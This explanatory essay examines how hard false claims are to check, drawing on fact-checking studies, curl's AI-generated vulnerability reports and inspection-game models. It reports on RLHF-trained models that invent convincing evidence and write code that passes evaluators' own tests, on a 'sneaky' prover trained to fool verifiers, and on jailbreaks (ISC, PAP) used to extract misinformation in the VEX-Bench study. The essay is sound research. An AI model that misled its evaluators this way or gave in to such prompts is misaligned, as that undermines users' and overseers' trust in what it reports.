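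These all appear to be estimates by people who know the work rather than measurements. The lower ends are fairly close, but the upper ends range from one day to two weeks. Some of the longer times presumably include waiting for replies. Professionals also do more than a private recipient needs to. Fan and colleagues point out that professionals often investigate alternative interpretations of a claim and write an article explaining how they reached their verdict. A user who only wants to know whether to rely on a number does not need the article.

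Even so, the range is informative. Two weeks of full-time work is about 300 times as long as 15 minutes. The difficulty of finding the data depends on the claim and the available records, so it would affect an amateur as well. An evaluation that used a single professional checking time for every false claim, such as the average, would hide these differences and be no better than a plain count, because every claim would carry the same weight.

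Fan and colleagues timed non-professionals by giving online crowdworkers 500 claims that professionals had already checked, along with a search engine that left out fact-checking sites. The crowdworkers took 8.8 minutes per claim on average, including writing a short justification. Graduate students who volunteered for a smaller version took about twice as long and agreed with the professionals more often. Amateurs were faster than professionals partly because they did less. If asked how many people had bought a product, a professional would confirm the year, find out how the seller counted purchases and break the figure down by country, while an amateur would probably search for a total and trust it.

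In the same study, some crowdworkers first read a brief that broke the claim into about three questions and answered them. With these briefs, checking was faster, at around seven minutes, and accuracy rose by 10 per cent. The briefs gave background without arguing for a verdict, unlike the explanations in the CSIRO experiment, which may be why the results differ. The best briefs had an unfair advantage because the people who wrote the questions had read the professionals' published fact-checks. About 45 per cent of the crowdworkers who received those briefs never used the search engine, although people who skipped it were less accurate.

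Fan and colleagues also asked people to rate how difficult each check had been. The ratings barely predicted accuracy. People did equally well on claims they called medium and hard, and only 4 per cent better on those they called easy. This is a problem for Huang and colleagues' benchmark and for any other evaluation that relies on ratings of how hard a claim is to check instead of watching people check it. The result leaves open whether the ratings tracked the time people spent, because someone can know that a check took a long time without knowing whether their verdict was right.

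### When the time stays the same and the misses rise

A fixed-time test is useful for comparing two versions of a model. If people have the same few minutes to check each version and miss more errors in the second, the second version's errors are harder to detect. The best-known test of this kind is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard method that trains a model to produce answers people approve of. Asking people about every answer would be too slow, so developers usually train a separate model to predict human approval and use its predictions as the reward.

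Wen and colleagues compared small language models before and after this training on two tasks. In the first, from a test set called QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. Most of the 35 evaluators described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. In the second task, from a set called APPS, the model wrote a short program. Ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own test cases.

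A checker's habits can become the model's training target, as they did in the reward for programs. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Whether a program passed those two tests predicted an evaluator's verdict nearly as well as another evaluator's verdict did.

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their work more often. Evaluators' false positive rate (their miss rate) rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent on QuALITY and from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent on APPS. The paper's abstract gives these increases as 24.1 and 18.3 per cent, but they are percentage points; the relative increase was about 60 per cent in both cases. Evaluators tossing a coin would have missed half of the wrong answers on QuALITY, so they were worse than chance at catching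 them once the models had been trained.

Measuring checking time would have revealed almost none of this. On QuALITY, evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training. On APPS, their checking time rose 3 per cent, from 540 seconds on the original model's programs to 558 on the trained model's, and they wrote slightly more tests. Evaluators missed more errors after training even though they put in at least as much effort.

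Wen and colleagues looked at how the trained models achieved this. On QuALITY, both the original and trained models made up evidence, but the original model's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model made up more convincing evidence, in one case including economic statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Its arguments also no longer contradicted themselves. On APPS, the trained model wrote more tangled programs with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of following the logic. One of its programs passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's.

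### Faults in the training, and training for easier checks

A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the explanation for these results. They reviewed the training code and found what they consider major bugs. On QuALITY, they found that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could not reward correctness, so the trained model could do no better than offer a plausible argument. The code also cut the passages short, so the trained model rarely received enough of the story either.

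The programming task had similar problems. About 35 per cent of the prompts were cut short, and the model's replies had a low length limit. Chandna and colleagues suggest this may have pushed the model towards denser programs, which would partly explain why people found them hard to read. When they repeated one of the experiments with the QuALITY faults corrected, the training appeared to make the model much more accurate instead of more misleading.

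The original paper contains a result that fits the critique. In a side experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead of for winning approval. Accuracy improved, and these models misled evaluators far less often than those trained for approval. Models seem to become misleading when they are rewarded for looking right by a source that cannot determine what is right. How far this applies to commercial models depends on how often their developers reward answers that nobody has the means to check. Chandna and colleagues say explicitly that they are not questioning whether optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead.

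The study's faults mostly don't affect its measurements of people. The evaluators saw the whole story, and they accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers after spending the same time on them. So the study is good evidence that the miss rate can rise by half or more while checking time barely changes, but weak evidence that ordinary training causes such a rise.

Training can also make answers easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used school mathematics problems to show that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its written solutions harder for people to follow. To counter this, they trained a small model to judge solutions and a stronger model to write them in two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky". They rewarded the stronger model for correct solutions that the small model accepted when it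 played the helpful role, and for wrong solutions that the small model accepted when it played the sneaky role. Over repeated rounds, the small model became harder to fool.

They then gave the solutions to people with limited time. Although the training had used a small model in place of people, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions as training went on. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The method therefore produces a model whose work is easier to check and, as a by-product, another that is better at deceiving people, so the developer has to keep the two apart.

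The problem that Kirchner and colleagues set out to fix has since turned up in image descriptions. When Pang and colleagues trained for accuracy, people were less likely to catch the errors that remained. A developer who counted only the mistakes would have recorded only an improvement. Detecting such a change takes a modest amount of work, since Wen and colleagues' entire human study took 150 hours. But it can be done only on tasks where researchers already know the right answers, and for many of the claims that are hardest to check, nobody has paid to find the answers.

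## Whether a falsehood costs more to refute than to produce

In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* and then watched the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on a political talk show. His remark is now called Brandolini's law, and the broader idea that a falsehood takes more effort to refute than to produce is called the refutation asymmetry. The law began as an adage, not a finding. Itamar points out in *Brandolini's Law* that it is sometimes wrong and offers a weaker version, that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create.

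Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, gave a typical example during the COVID-19 pandemic: a popular video of medical misinformation made by a pineapple importer. Yates said the video took 15 minutes to make and three days to fact-check, roughly 100 times as long at eight hours a day. As usual with professional fact-checks, part of that time went on tasks a viewer wouldn't need to do, such as transcribing interviews and writing an article.

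The adage combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that checking a statement takes more effort than producing it, that a false statement takes more effort to check than a true one, and that a flood of easily produced statements can use up all the time people have for checking, however little effort each one takes. An evaluation that weights false statements by the effort needed to check them doesn't depend on any of these claims, because it only needs some false statements to take more effort to check than others. But the claims do affect how far recipients can protect themselves by checking, and who bears the burden of doing so.

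The experience of professional debunkers is weak evidence that falsehoods are generally harder to refute than to produce. A commenter on *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, argues that most bullshit never convinces anyone, so nobody has to refute it. Debunkers mainly see the claims that have spread, perhaps because they suit a prejudice or because someone is paying to promote them, and these may be unusually hard to refute. How hard a claim is to refute also depends on what counts as a refutation. One example, from another comment on the post, is the claim that beautiful parents are more likely to have daughters. It would be very hard to prove this false, but it is fairly easy to show that the published evidence for it is extremely weak.

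### How VEX-Bench priced writing and checking

In VEX-Bench, released in September 2026, Huang and colleagues measured the cost of both producing a falsehood and refuting it. They took 60 topics from news coverage between January 2025 and March 2026, such as the return of measles and central banks' decisions on interest rates, and removed the names of people, institutions and countries. For each topic, a language model either made up an article or rewrote a real one to make it misleading. The articles were 200–400 words long and came with a source, contact details and a statement of the central false claim. Seven models each attempted all 120 tasks with seven prompting methods, for a total of 5,880 attempts.

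Some prompts asked openly for a misleading article. Others asked for a dry encyclopedia entry containing a false fact, or used a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. Huang and colleagues then scored each combination of model and method for verification complexity, meaning how strongly an article would claim a fact-checker's attention and how hard it looks to settle. The overall score is:

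VEX = share of attempts that gave a valid article × share that the model did not refuse × average of the five ratings

The score therefore rises when a model complies more often, even if its articles are no harder to check. For made-up articles, a jailbreak called ISC scored highest, at 69.0 out of 100, because it almost always worked. The plain request scored 7.7, and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.5, produced nothing usable from it. A method called PAP, which surrounds the request with persuasive arguments, produced the articles that looked hardest to check, but it scored only 27.7 overall because the models refused about half the time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked as the riskiest model on average across the methods.

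In a separate step, an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each article. It split the article into 10 to 20 claims, searched the web, opened the pages it found and copied out the passages relevant to each claim. If the agent called a claim refuted without a passage that contradicted it, a program changed the verdict to "insufficient". When the agent checked a rewritten article, it was not allowed to treat the original as special evidence.

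The writing costs come from the bills for using each model. The checking costs are estimates, with each web search priced at 2.5 cents and the language model's cost based on the length of the agent's transcript.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Checking ÷ writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
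| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1.11 | 16.61 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147.2 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |
| All models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The overall ratio of 12.4 is close to Brandolini's order of magnitude, but this is partly a coincidence that depends on prices. The most expensive articles to check cost only 1.4 times as much as the cheapest, while the cost of writing them varied more than thirtyfold. Grok's ratio of 169 is therefore mostly due to its low writing cost. If writing gets cheaper, the ratio will rise even if nothing becomes harder to check. Using a cheaper model for checking would lower the ratio only a little, because the search fees alone were about 110 times the cost of writing with Grok.

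The checking was also fairly shallow. At 2.5 cents per search, the average article got fewer than five searches for its 10 to 20 claims. The agent spent almost the same on articles that looked hard to check as on those that looked easy. Raters gave PAP's made-up articles 79 out of 100 for verification cost and gave 48 to those from MisinfoQA, the method that asks for an informative article. The agent spent an average of 17.4 cents on each PAP article and 16.9 cents on each MisinfoQA article. This is probably because it stopped when a claim needed an expert or private data, since the articles that looked most expensive to check also had more claims marked "insufficient". The table therefore gives the price of running a fixed procedure, which is less than the price of reaching an answer. Professional annotators in the Japanese study cost $7.50 per claim. At that rate, checking ten claims would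 cost about 5,000 times as much as writing the average article.

These results support the claim that checking an article costs more than producing it, at least when one machine writes the article and another tries to check all of it. They don't show that falsehood is the reason, because a model can write a true article for about the same money, and checking every claim in it would cost a similar amount.

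### Whether being false adds to the cost

Huang and colleagues published prices only for the articles that models wrote, so readers can't tell whether a false article costs more to check than a true one. A direct comparison was possible, because the agent also checked the real articles that the models had rewritten. It found support for about 96 per cent of the claims in the real articles.

False claims don't seem to cost this agent much more to check than true ones, based on a rough comparison of individual models. The agent found support for 98 per cent of the claims in articles that GPT-5.4 made up using DisinfoCap, a method that asks for a news article supporting a given narrative, but for only 12 per cent in Kimi-K2.5's. If false claims cost much more to check, Kimi's articles should have been more expensive overall, but checking them cost 16.6 cents on average, compared with 16.9 for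 GPT-5.4's. These averages cover different mixtures of methods and tasks, so they can't rule out a difference.

There is also no general reason to expect false claims to be harder to check than true ones, since some claims are easier to check when they are false and others when they are true. A checker can refute the claim that a program has no security holes by finding one, but a checker who finds none has to keep looking. The reverse holds for the invented survey figure. If the survey contained the figure, the user would on average find it halfway through, but because it doesn't, the user has to read to the end. The falsehood therefore doubles the average reading time, while the subscription costs the same either way.

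An honest source can shorten the search for a figure by giving a page number. If a dishonest source does the same, the user needs only a minute to see that the figure isn't on that page. The time needed to check a claim may therefore depend more on how the source presents it than on whether it is true.

### What happened to curl's maintainers

Curl is a free program for transferring data, with many billions of installations, and its security depends partly on strangers who report flaws. Its maintainers have spent several years checking such reports under pressure. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, describes how the project handled them in September 2025 in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Three or four reports arrived each week, and a team of seven assessed them. An assessment took between a few hours and several days and usually involved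 several team members. Most reports turned out not to describe a security problem, and the team dismissed those quickly.

AI made false vulnerability reports easy to write. In slides for a talk in October 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg examines one. It described a dangerous function that doesn't exist in curl, a crash that doesn't happen, and a session with a debugging tool that nobody had run. A maintainer can refute a report like this quickly by searching the code for the function's name. The strain on maintainers came from having to refute many such reports a day. On 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for reported flaws, which removed one reason to send false ones.

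Reports then returned in large numbers, but they were better. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg describes them as "typically accurate and correct", though much too wordy, and says the project can't ignore them because some reveal real flaws. The better reports take longer to assess. Stenberg finds that AI tools are very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug is a security problem, so the maintainers have to judge that themselves. Once they have confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. True claims can therefore take more work to check than false ones, since maintainers can rule out an invented function in a moment but may need days to assess a real bug with doubtful consequences.

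The number of reports became the main problem. Stenberg wrote in the *Daniel's week* newsletter of 24 October 2026 that about ten had arrived each day that week, and that sorting them had taken up most of the week. Reports were arriving at about twenty times the rate of a year earlier. If each report takes four hours to assess, the low end of Stenberg's range, the team would have spent about 14 hours a week on assessment at the old rate. At ten reports a day it would need 280 hours, equivalent to seven people working full-time on curl. Stenberg remarks in *The pressure* (2026) that "no one counts my hours anyway", so the real total is unknown.

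The project responded by changing who does the checking. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help to assess them, and has kept only the serious ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) attributes the change entirely to an "avalanche" of reports that had overloaded the main maintainers. More than 90 per cent of submissions in recent years had fallen below the threshold for staying private. The project also limited each contributor to two open proposals for code changes, which makes contributors do some of the sorting themselves by choosing what to send.

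Senders can also do part of the checking. On 5 November curl received an email from a scanning service that Anthropic runs and the project had asked to join. It listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, all but one low severity, and 23 ordinary bugs. Each vulnerability came with a report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested fix. A maintainer who can reproduce a problem by running a file doesn't have to work out from a description whether it is real. Even so, nobody had yet analysed the 23 ordinary bugs 13 days later, when Stenberg wrote about the email in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

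Curl's experience is good evidence that easily produced claims can exhaust a fixed capacity to check them, and it shows that the claims don't need to be false. It also shows that a plain reading of Brandolini's law can mislead, because the true reports of 2026 put more pressure on the team than the false reports of 2025, which were easy to refute individually.

### How many people check facts

Fact-checking organisations have limited capacity too, and it has begun to shrink. The Reporters' Lab at Duke University counted 437 active projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ryan (2026) reports in *2026 census* that about ten projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped, the first year in the lab's records that closures outnumbered openings three to one. The total is still more than double what it was ten years ago. The projects cover 116 countries and 70 languages,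 an average of about six projects per language.

Fact-checkers' main difficulty is money. Many depended on social media companies for funding, and Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in early 2025. In a survey of more than 100 organisations by the International Fact-Checking Network, three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. Nearly half had lost revenue in the past year, and over a third had cut staff. The census counts projects, not people or completed checks, so capacity may have fallen by more than the 4 per cent drop in projects since the previous June.

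At VEX-Bench's average price, $1,000 pays for about 69,000 misleading articles. If each of the 437 projects checked one a day and nothing else, they would need more than five months to check them all. That comparison overstates the problem because fact-checkers can ignore an article that nobody reads. Curl's maintainers can't ignore reports in the same way, since an unread report may describe a real flaw. Large numbers of cheap claims do the most damage where the recipient has to deal with every one, or can't tell which ones matter without doing much of the work of checking them. Huang and colleagues note that fact-checkers choose what to check partly by how important and credible it looks, so an article that looks important and credible can take up their time even if it would never have reached many readers.

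### When checking is the cheaper side

Many claims can be refuted by finding one decisive error. Huang and colleagues print in full an example written by Grok, which reports that the US Federal Reserve voted unanimously to hold interest rates. Three paragraphs later, it says that one governor dissented and lost the vote 9–1. A reader can tell from those two sentences, without searching, that the article contains an error. The checking agent went on to examine the inflation figures, the jobs figures and an economist's job title. A reader would need all that work to learn which parts were true, but not to decide whether to rely on the article.

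This saving of effort is largest when the producer has put a lot of work into the falsehood. A commenter on *bullshit asymmetry principle* argues that Brandolini's law is false, because mathematicians need very little time to reject most bad proofs of famous problems. The commenter also cites the food researcher Brian Wansink, who spent decades building a body of work that sceptics took apart with much less effort. Others replied that Wansink's conclusions had already spread into popular advice on eating, and that correcting that advice would take far longer. Both sides can be right, because persuading the public is a separate task from checking the papers.

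A refutation can also be reused. Several people who run the same AI tool on curl's code may report the same flaw, and one assessment answers all their reports once someone recognises the duplicates. Reuse helps little with a claim that an assistant makes up for one user, because nobody else has received the claim and so no earlier check exists.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, uses the phrase "asymmetry of verification" for tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Wei also gives examples of the opposite in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it, and a person can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Other tasks take about as long to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers.

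Wei also argues that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to check, and good tests do much the same for code. Somebody has to produce the key or the tests, but only once. According to Wei's "verifier's law", the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If that is right, training will remove errors fastest from work that people can already check easily, and the errors that remain will tend to be the ones that are hard to check.

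John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, doubts that checking an answer is easier in general than producing one. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he traces the common belief that it is to computer science and the study of NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts believe that many of these problems are hard to solve, so within this class checking is easier than solving. But that is partly because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check.

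Wentworth's counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Such a program is trivial to write, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

In the replies, one commenter questions how much this matters in practice, since people often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it, and can judge whether software is useful to them without being able to write it. Wentworth answers that these checks look easy because nobody expects them to catch everything, and that if missing an error in a scientific paper carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review one. The commenter replies that under the same rule nobody would dare to write one either, and that a reasonable chance of detection is often enough. In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth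 guesses that much of a wider disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano stems from different views on whether checking solutions is generally easy.

Finding a flaw and confirming it are different tasks. A security hole may take months to find, but once somebody points to the line of code, others can usually confirm it quickly. Critics can therefore reduce the effort of checking an AI system's claims, provided that they find the flaw. The hard case is an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that nobody can locate with reasonable effort.

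A recipient can also refuse to accept a claim unless it comes with evidence that is easy to check. One commenter notes that multiplying two large primes takes almost no effort, but someone who sees only the product may find it extremely hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the primes, the recipient can check that they are prime and multiply them in moments. Most of the effort of checking arose because the producer withheld information they already had. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and receives one that is impossible to follow can send it back and ask for a simpler one.

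Computer-checked proofs apply this rule to some of the hardest claims people make. A person or an AI system writes the argument in a formal language, and a program such as Lean checks every step. Anyone with the files can run Lean again without understanding the proof or trusting its author, and a proof with a gap would fail.

Someone must still check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem. Lean verifies that the proof establishes the statement in the file, but it can't detect that a definition is too narrow or that an extra assumption has made the problem easier. Reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less time than reading the proof, but the reader must know both the subject and the formal language.

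## Why a claim that is harder to check may do more harm

Few claims come with a machine-checkable proof, so recipients usually have to decide whether checking is worth the effort. The case for giving extra weight to hard-to-check falsehoods depends on three assumptions: a false claim does harm when someone believes it and acts on it, checking it first prevents the harm, and people check less when checking is harder. If these assumptions hold, then of two false claims with equal stakes, the one that is harder to check will do more harm on average.

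Each step can fail, because a recipient may distrust a claim without checking it, a check may give the wrong answer, and a careful person may check everything, however hard that is. Even if every step holds, the argument doesn't show how much more harm the harder-to-check claim does. A simple model of the recipient's choice can show this, and in that model the harm stops rising once checking takes more effort than it is worth.

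### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose that a share p of a source's claims are false, and that acting on a false one costs the recipient L, the stakes. A check costs c and, for now, always gives the right answer. A recipient who never checks loses pL per claim on average. A recipient who always checks pays c for every claim, true or false, but never loses L. Checking is therefore worthwhile when c is below pL, and a sensible recipient's average loss is:

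loss per claim = the smaller of c and pL

If 10 per cent of the claims are false and the stakes are $200, then pL is $20. If a check costs $7.50, the price per claim in the Japanese study, the recipient will make it and lose $7.50 per claim. If a check costs $50, the recipient will skip it and lose $20 per claim on average. The average loss is the same if a check costs $500, because the recipient will skip that too.

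Below the cap, the recipient loses only the effort spent on checking, and most of that effort goes to true claims. At $7.50 a check, the recipient spends $75 for each false claim caught, because nine in ten checks are of true claims. A test that counted only the false claims people acted on would record no harm below the cap.

The cap depends on the stakes, which differ between recipients. This table gives the average loss per claim for three people who receive claims from the same source, with 10 per cent of them false:

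| Stakes | $7.50 check | $50 check | $500 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $200 | $7.50 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| $2,000 | $7.50 | $50.00 | $200.00 |
| Average of the three | $6.67 | $25.00 | $75.00 |

The person with $50 at stake never checks, so the cost of checking doesn't affect them. The person with $2,000 at stake pays for the $50 check but not the $500 one. In a group with varied stakes, harm keeps rising with the cost of checking as long as someone still has enough at stake to pay it, but more slowly than the cost does.

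Real checks also make mistakes. Let m be the miss rate, f the share of true claims that the checker wrongly rejects, and V the value of acting on a true claim. A check then saves p(1 − m)L by catching false claims and loses (1 − p)fV by throwing away true ones, so it is worthwhile when:

c < p(1 − m)L − (1 − p)fV

If V is $30, the most that a check is worth falls from $20 to $12.37 at the error rates of people who had the full article in the CSIRO experiment (a miss rate of 26 per cent, with 9 per cent of true answers rejected). At the error rates of people who had AI explanations (60 and 2 per cent), it falls to $7.46, and the $7.50 check is no longer worth making. An unreliable check can therefore deter a recipient as effectively as an expensive one.

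A recipient can also ignore the claim, which costs (1 − p)V, the value of the true claims given up. With perfect checks, the loss per claim becomes the smallest of c, pL and (1 − p)V. If a true claim is worth only $10, ignoring the source costs $9 per claim, less than the $20 from trusting it without checking. The recipient will still make a $7.50 check but will ignore any claim that costs $50 to check. Ignoring those claims keeps the recipient from acting on a falsehood, so the only harm is the lost value of the true ones.

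### Why an accurate source gets fewer checks

Suppose the source improves, so that only 2 per cent of its claims are false. With $200 at stake on each claim, a check is now worth at most $4, so the recipient stops paying $7.50 for one. Over 1,000 claims, the recipient used to spend $7,500 on checks and catch all 100 false claims. Now the recipient spends nothing on checks and loses $4,000 to the 20 claims that are still false. The recipient is $3,500 better off but acts on 20 false claims instead of none.

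Drawing on earlier research into automation, Naito (2026) writes in *Flow-by-Flow* that people check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of those that occur. Naito also points out that an institution can respond only to the errors it detects. If a source makes 20 errors a month and reviewers catch half, the institution knows of ten. If the reviewers check less and catch only a quarter, it knows of five, and the source appears to have improved. A recipient who judges the source by the errors they have noticed may then check even less.

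### When the speaker responds to checking

So far the share of false claims has been fixed. But a speaker who gains from falsehoods may tell more of them when recipients check less. Game theorists study this kind of conflict as the inspection game. The standard version concerns police and potential offenders, but it also fits a speaker and a recipient. The speaker chooses whether to lie, and the recipient, not knowing that choice, chooses whether to check. The speaker gains g from a lie the recipient accepts and incurs a penalty F for one the recipient catches.

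As long as a check costs less than the stakes, neither side can settle on a single choice. If the speaker always lied, the recipient would always check, and lying would stop paying. If the speaker then stopped lying, the recipient would stop checking, and lying would pay again. The only equilibrium is one where both sides vary what they do unpredictably, at rates that leave the other side with no better option:

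- The recipient is indifferent between checking and not checking when c = pL, so the speaker lies at the rate p = c/L.
- The speaker is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when (1 − q)g = qF, where q is the share of claims the recipient checks. The recipient therefore checks at the rate q = g/(g + F).

With $200 at stake, the speaker in equilibrium lies 3.75 per cent of the time if a check costs $7.50 and 25 per cent of the time if it costs $50. If a successful lie gains the speaker $10 and the penalty for a caught lie is $90, the recipient checks 10 per cent of the claims in both cases. Here a higher checking cost increases lying and leaves the checking rate unchanged, contrary to the original argument. The conclusion still holds, and the harm is greater than in that argument. The recipient loses the cost of one check per claim on average, whether or not they check, so a claim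 that costs $50 to check does $50 of harm instead of $20. The loss rises dollar for dollar with the checking cost until it reaches the full stakes, or until the recipient does better by ignoring the speaker.

The formula for how often the speaker lies does not include the penalty for lying. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, explains that when two sides try to outsmart each other, each side's incentives affect only the other side's behaviour. A harsher penalty makes the speaker more cautious, so the recipient checks less, and lying returns to its old rate. *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes this result as a paradox that undermines the case for deterrence. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) gives the same result as a possible explanation for why many field studies failed to find less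 crime where punishments were harsher.

People only partly follow the theory. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the game in the laboratory and concluded that penalties reduce offending because people don't fully anticipate how the other side will react.

The paradox also depends on the recipient being unable to commit to a rate of checking in advance. If a recipient promised to check slightly more than 10 per cent of the claims, and the speaker believed it, the speaker would no longer gain by lying. At $7.50 a check, keeping the promise would cost about 75 cents per claim, a tenth of what the recipient loses without it. A heavier penalty would reduce that cost further. An individual user can hardly make such a promise credible, but an auditor with a published testing schedule might.

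A recipient who can commit may also be able to choose which claims to check. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend published a model of lending in which only the borrower sees what a project has earned, and the lender has to pay to find out. The best contract in the model sets a fixed repayment, and the lender checks only when the borrower says they can't make it. Borrowers who repay in full gain nothing by lying about their profits, so checking them would waste money. Ordinary debt works roughly this way, with bankruptcy proceedings as the check. By the same reasoning, if a coding agent was rewarded in training for reporting success, its user should check a report that all the tests passed before a report that three failed.

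### When a trained model resembles such a speaker

Training can make a language model behave like the speaker in the game, even if the model calculates none of this. If raters approve the claims they don't check and mark down the falsehoods they catch, training rewards the kinds of falsehood they leave unchecked and discourages the rest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes the general mechanism. An AI system optimizes for whatever people measure, and checking normally corrects it where the measure departs from what they wanted, but this correction is lost where checking is too difficult or expensive. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is a small example, because they modelled the reward on the evaluators' own simple tests.

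The resemblance depends on what the developer rewards. It is close if the reward depends on whether a person or a program accepts the claim. It is weak if the developer knows the right answers and rewards only those, because the reward then penalises a falsehood however hard it is for a user to detect. The resemblance also depends on the time span. A finished model doesn't lie more to a user who has stopped checking unless it can tell that the user has stopped, so the share of false claims is more or less fixed for any one version of a model, and the cap applies. If a developer trains each new version on users' approval of the last, falsehoods may build up among the claims that users rarely check, and the inspection game becomes the better guide.

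Even then, the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The rate is unlikely to be exactly c/L, because raters have different stakes from users, and there is no reason to expect a model to sort its claims by how hard they are to check as neatly as the formula does.

### Whether people check less when it costs more

The most direct experimental evidence comes from Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues' *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They gave 731 people mazes with four possible exits and a simulated AI that suggested the right exit 80 per cent of the time. Over five studies, they varied how hard it was to check the suggestion and recorded how often people accepted a wrong one.

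People solving mazes with an AI's help accepted more of its wrong suggestions in a medium maze (25 by 25 squares) than in an easy one (10 by 10). In a hard maze (50 by 50), they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI drew its proposed path on the maze, because they could see where the path went through a wall. The drawing made no clear difference in the smaller mazes. When the AI wrote its route as a list of moves such as "left, up, right", people did no better than with no explanation, presumably because following the list was about as much work as solving the maze. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong suggestion.

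Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the stakes. In the hard maze, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Both results fit the model, in which people compare c with pL. The bonus result is especially useful because only the reward changed between conditions. The comparison between maze sizes is less clear, since some people may have tried to check a large maze and made a mistake. Mazes are also unusual in that all the evidence is on the screen.

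Patent offices provide some evidence from professionals whose everyday decisions have real consequences. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Having less time per application has much the same effect as making each application harder to check. Promotion may change an examiner's work in other ways too, but this pattern is what we would expect if claims that are harder to check do more harm.

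Ordinary chatbot users seem to decide whether to check an answer more by habit than by calculation. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with the help of a chatbot that was right half the time. A button beside the chatbot opened a web search, and a browser extension recorded the pages people visited. Eighty-two people consulted websites other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether people checked depended almost not at all on the question, and they were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. People who trusted chatbots in general checked much less.

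Money can't explain this split. A correct answer earned ten pence, so a 50 per cent chance of being wrong justified five pence worth of checking, or about 14 seconds at the study's pay rate of £12.50 an hour. The people who checked every question probably did more than the reward was worth, and those who checked none may have believed that the chatbot was nearly always right. People were indeed more likely to visit other websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But Yazan and colleagues kept the search one click away for every question, so the study doesn't test what happens when checking becomes harder. It does suggest that many people decide whether to check based on their opinion of the source, before they consider the particular claim. A small change in how hard a claim is to check may not affect whether those people check it.

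A review published in June explains why evidence on this point is scarce. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in their summary table looked at reliance, but only six looked at checking and two at doubt. If people rely less on wrong answers when an AI system cites its sources, they may have checked the sources, or the citations may have put them on their guard. The maze experiments have the same gap because they recorded which suggestions people accepted, but not whether people checked them.

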